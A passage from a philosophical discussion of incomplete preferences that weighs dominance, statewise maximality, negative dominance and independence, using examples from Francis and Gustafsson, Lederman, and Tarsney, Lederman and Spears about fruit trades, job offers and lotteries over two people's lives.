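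If incomplete preferences are rational, dominance and statewise maximality cannot both be right. Francis and Gustafsson defend dominance. They first consider the argument that people may adopt any attitude they know they would have if they were fully informed. Suppose one gamble pays 51 on heads and 50 on tails, and another pays 50 on heads and 51 on tails. A fully informed person would never be indifferent between them, but someone who doesn't know how the coin will land should be.

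They also consider the argument that only final results matter, so a state counts for nothing if the agent cannot rank the two results in it. This leads to a cycle. Take three gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lawyer, plus a dollar | Poet | Lawyer |
| Second | Lawyer | Lawyer, plus a dollar | Poet |
| Third | Poet | Lawyer | Lawyer, plus a dollar |

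The first gamble gives a better result than the second in state 1, and the agent cannot rank their results in the other two states. Likewise, the second gives a better result than the third in state 2, and the third a better result than the first in state 3, with the other states unranked. Ignoring the unranked states would require the agent to prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, although all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

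Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that preferences are transitive. The second, known as the sure-thing principle, is that if two gambles give the same result in some state, only the other states matter to their ranking. The third is that when all the results can be ranked against each other, only their probabilities matter.

These assumptions are enough to support dominance here. Suppose there are three equally likely states and the person ranks unemployment below both careers. The first gamble gives lawyer, poet and unemployed in states 1, 2 and 3. The person is indifferent to swapping lawyer and unemployed, because those two results are ranked and state 2 is unchanged. This swap gives unemployed, poet, lawyer. For the same reason, the person is indifferent to the next two swaps. Swapping unemployed and poet gives poet, unemployed, lawyer,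 and then swapping unemployed and lawyer gives poet, lawyer, unemployed. By transitivity, the person is indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both give unemployed in state 3, so the person must also be indifferent between lawyer on heads with poet on tails and the reverse. Adding a dollar to every prize in one of them makes that one better.

The torn agent faces a similar choice if the prizes are tickets for gambles. Suppose one gamble gives a sure 51 on heads and a ticket paying 21 or 101 on tails, while the other gives B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the torn agent cannot rank the two prizes. But the first gamble pays 51 half the time and 21 or 101 a quarter of the time each, while the second pays 50, 20 and 100 with the same chances. Anyone who wants more money should take the first. Statewise maximality does not strictly apply, because tickets are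 not final results, but the case shows that there can be a clear reason to choose one gamble even when the agent will be unable to rank the results.

Someone who accepts incomplete preferences can keep dominance and give up statewise maximality. They must then prefer a gamble while knowing that, whatever happens, they won't prefer its result. Ranking gambles by agreement across a set of utility functions already has this consequence, since every function ranks the sweetened gamble first. To keep statewise maximality, one would have to reject dominance and at least one of the three assumptions.

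### Negative dominance and independence

A weaker principle, which Lederman calls negative dominance, avoids the conflict with dominance. Under this principle, an agent who strictly prefers one gamble to another must strictly prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Any result of one gamble can be compared with any result of the other, so it does not matter which results occur together. In the hidden-dollar case, the principle permits a preference for the sweetened gamble, because a poet with an extra dollar is better off than a poet without one.

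If preferences are complete, negative dominance requires only that a gamble be at least as good as another if all of its results are at least as good as all of the other's. Hardly anyone would deny this. But Lederman shows that the principle can conflict with independence when preferences are incomplete.

His example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. The consumer cannot rank gaining 4 apples and losing 2 oranges against no change, or gaining 4 oranges and losing 2 apples against no change. What about a coin toss between these two trades? On average it brings one more apple and one more orange. Suppose the consumer is torn between two ways of weighting the fruit:

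| Option | Apple worth 0.3, orange 0.7 | Apple worth 0.7, orange 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 apples, lose 2 oranges | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Lose 2 apples, gain 4 oranges | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Coin toss between the two | 1 | 1 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss is better than no change under both weightings, so the consumer should prefer it. But the consumer prefers neither of its outcomes to no change, so preferring the toss violates negative dominance.

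Lederman proves that the problem does not depend on this way of modelling the consumer. Suppose the consumer is neutral towards risks that involve only one kind of fruit.

1. A coin toss between gaining and losing 4 apples is as good as no change, and so is a coin toss between gaining and losing 4 oranges.
2. By independence, an equal chance of all four results is also as good as no change.
3. Now add 4 oranges to the result that loses 4 apples, and 4 apples to the result that loses 4 oranges. By independence, the gamble is now better than no change.
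4. Two of the results are now a gain of 4 oranges, in one case with a loss of 4 apples. They differ only in apples, so an even chance of either is as good as their average, which is 4 oranges gained and 2 apples lost. In the same way, the other two average out to 4 apples gained and 2 oranges lost.
5. By independence again, a coin toss between these two trades is better than no change.

Negative dominance forbids the consumer to prefer this coin toss. The conflict does not depend on risk neutrality. Lederman also derives it for consumers who are risk averse or care less about each extra apple, as long as they consider any gamble over apples exactly as good as some certain number of apples, and likewise for oranges.

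Lederman himself explores giving up independence. He constructs a theory with incomplete preferences that satisfies negative dominance and only a weaker form of independence, and proves it consistent. Giving up full independence is a serious loss, because the representation of incomplete preferences by sets of utility functions relies on it.

The alternative is to give up negative dominance, as Francis and Gustafsson recommend. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job offers more pay and more holiday than the average. Someone could reasonably prefer the first job to the coin toss without being able to rank it against either of the other two jobs.

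The consumer's numbers support this response. Under each weighting, one trade is a large improvement and the other is slightly worse than no change. The consumer cannot say which trade is the good one, but under every weighting the coin toss offers an even chance of a large gain or a small loss. Negative dominance leaves this out because it depends only on whether the consumer ranks each pair of results, not on how the unranked results compare under each weighting.

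None of this applies to the torn agent's indecision between A and B, because their final payoffs are amounts of money and the agent can rank any two amounts. Its preferences satisfy both independence and negative dominance, which conflict when an agent cannot rank the final outcomes.

### Choosing lives for two people

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use negative dominance to argue for completeness. (They retitled the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* in 2025.) Their subject is which outcomes are better overall, rather than what one agent prefers. Suppose that the life of an artist and the life of a banker are unranked, and that a coin toss will decide the lives of two people:

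| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | First person artist, second person banker | First person banker, second person artist |
| Matched | Both artists, the first with a slightly better life | Both bankers |

The mixed lottery gives each person an even chance of either life. The matched lottery does the same, except that the first person's life as an artist would be slightly better. Under the principle that Tarsney and colleagues call personal good, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better chances and nobody worse chances, and doesn't change anyone's chance of existing. The matched lottery therefore seems better.

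But if the two lives are unranked, one artist and one banker should be unranked against two artists and against two bankers, even if one life is slightly improved. Every outcome of the matched lottery is then unranked against every outcome of the mixed one, so by negative dominance the matched lottery is not better.

The assumptions cannot all be true, and Tarsney and colleagues argue for rejecting the claim that some lives are unranked. The same contradiction follows if adding a person with a certain kind of life makes an outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good. The argument therefore also matters for theories of population ethics that treat populations of different sizes as incomparable.

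A defender of incompleteness can reject personal good. Some egalitarians would do so anyway, since they care about how equal people's lives turn out, not just about each person's chances. But Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting negative dominance is the most natural reply, especially for someone who sees incompleteness as indecision between several complete rankings.

Suppose, for example, that an artist's life is worth 10 and a banker's 8 on one ranking, that these values are reversed on the other, and that the slight improvement is worth 1. The mixed lottery always gives a total of 18. The matched lottery gives 21 on heads and 16 on tails on the first ranking, and 17 on heads and 20 on tails on the second. The matched lottery averages 18.5 on both rankings, so it ranks above the mixed lottery on both. One of its results is also better than anything in the mixed lottery, but that result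 is heads on the first ranking and tails on the second.

Rejecting negative dominance is a problem for some defenders of incompleteness, because it requires them to reject statewise maximality, which implies negative dominance. Statewise maximality is based on the idea, held by several philosophers, that people may defer to the preferences they would have with full information.

Someone who can rank all outcomes might still be unable to rank some lotteries over them, because they are undecided about risk. Tarsney and colleagues argue that personal good removes much of this incompleteness. For example, suppose two people both receive gamble B on the same coin toss, so that both get 20 or both get 100. Reversing the result for one of them leaves each person's chances unchanged, so by personal good the new lottery is as good as the old one. In the new lottery, one person gets 20 and the other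 gets 100 however the coin lands. If it does not matter who gets which amount, this lottery is as good as a sure outcome in which one person has 20 and the other has 100. Anyone who can rank that outcome against one in which both have 50 can therefore also rank giving both people B against giving both people A.

The step turns a question about risk into one about inequality. An egalitarian can object that giving two people 20 each has the advantage of making them equal, which giving one 20 and the other 100 does not. The principle of personal good also concerns what is better for a group, so it gives the torn agent, who is choosing only for itself, no reason to rank A against B.
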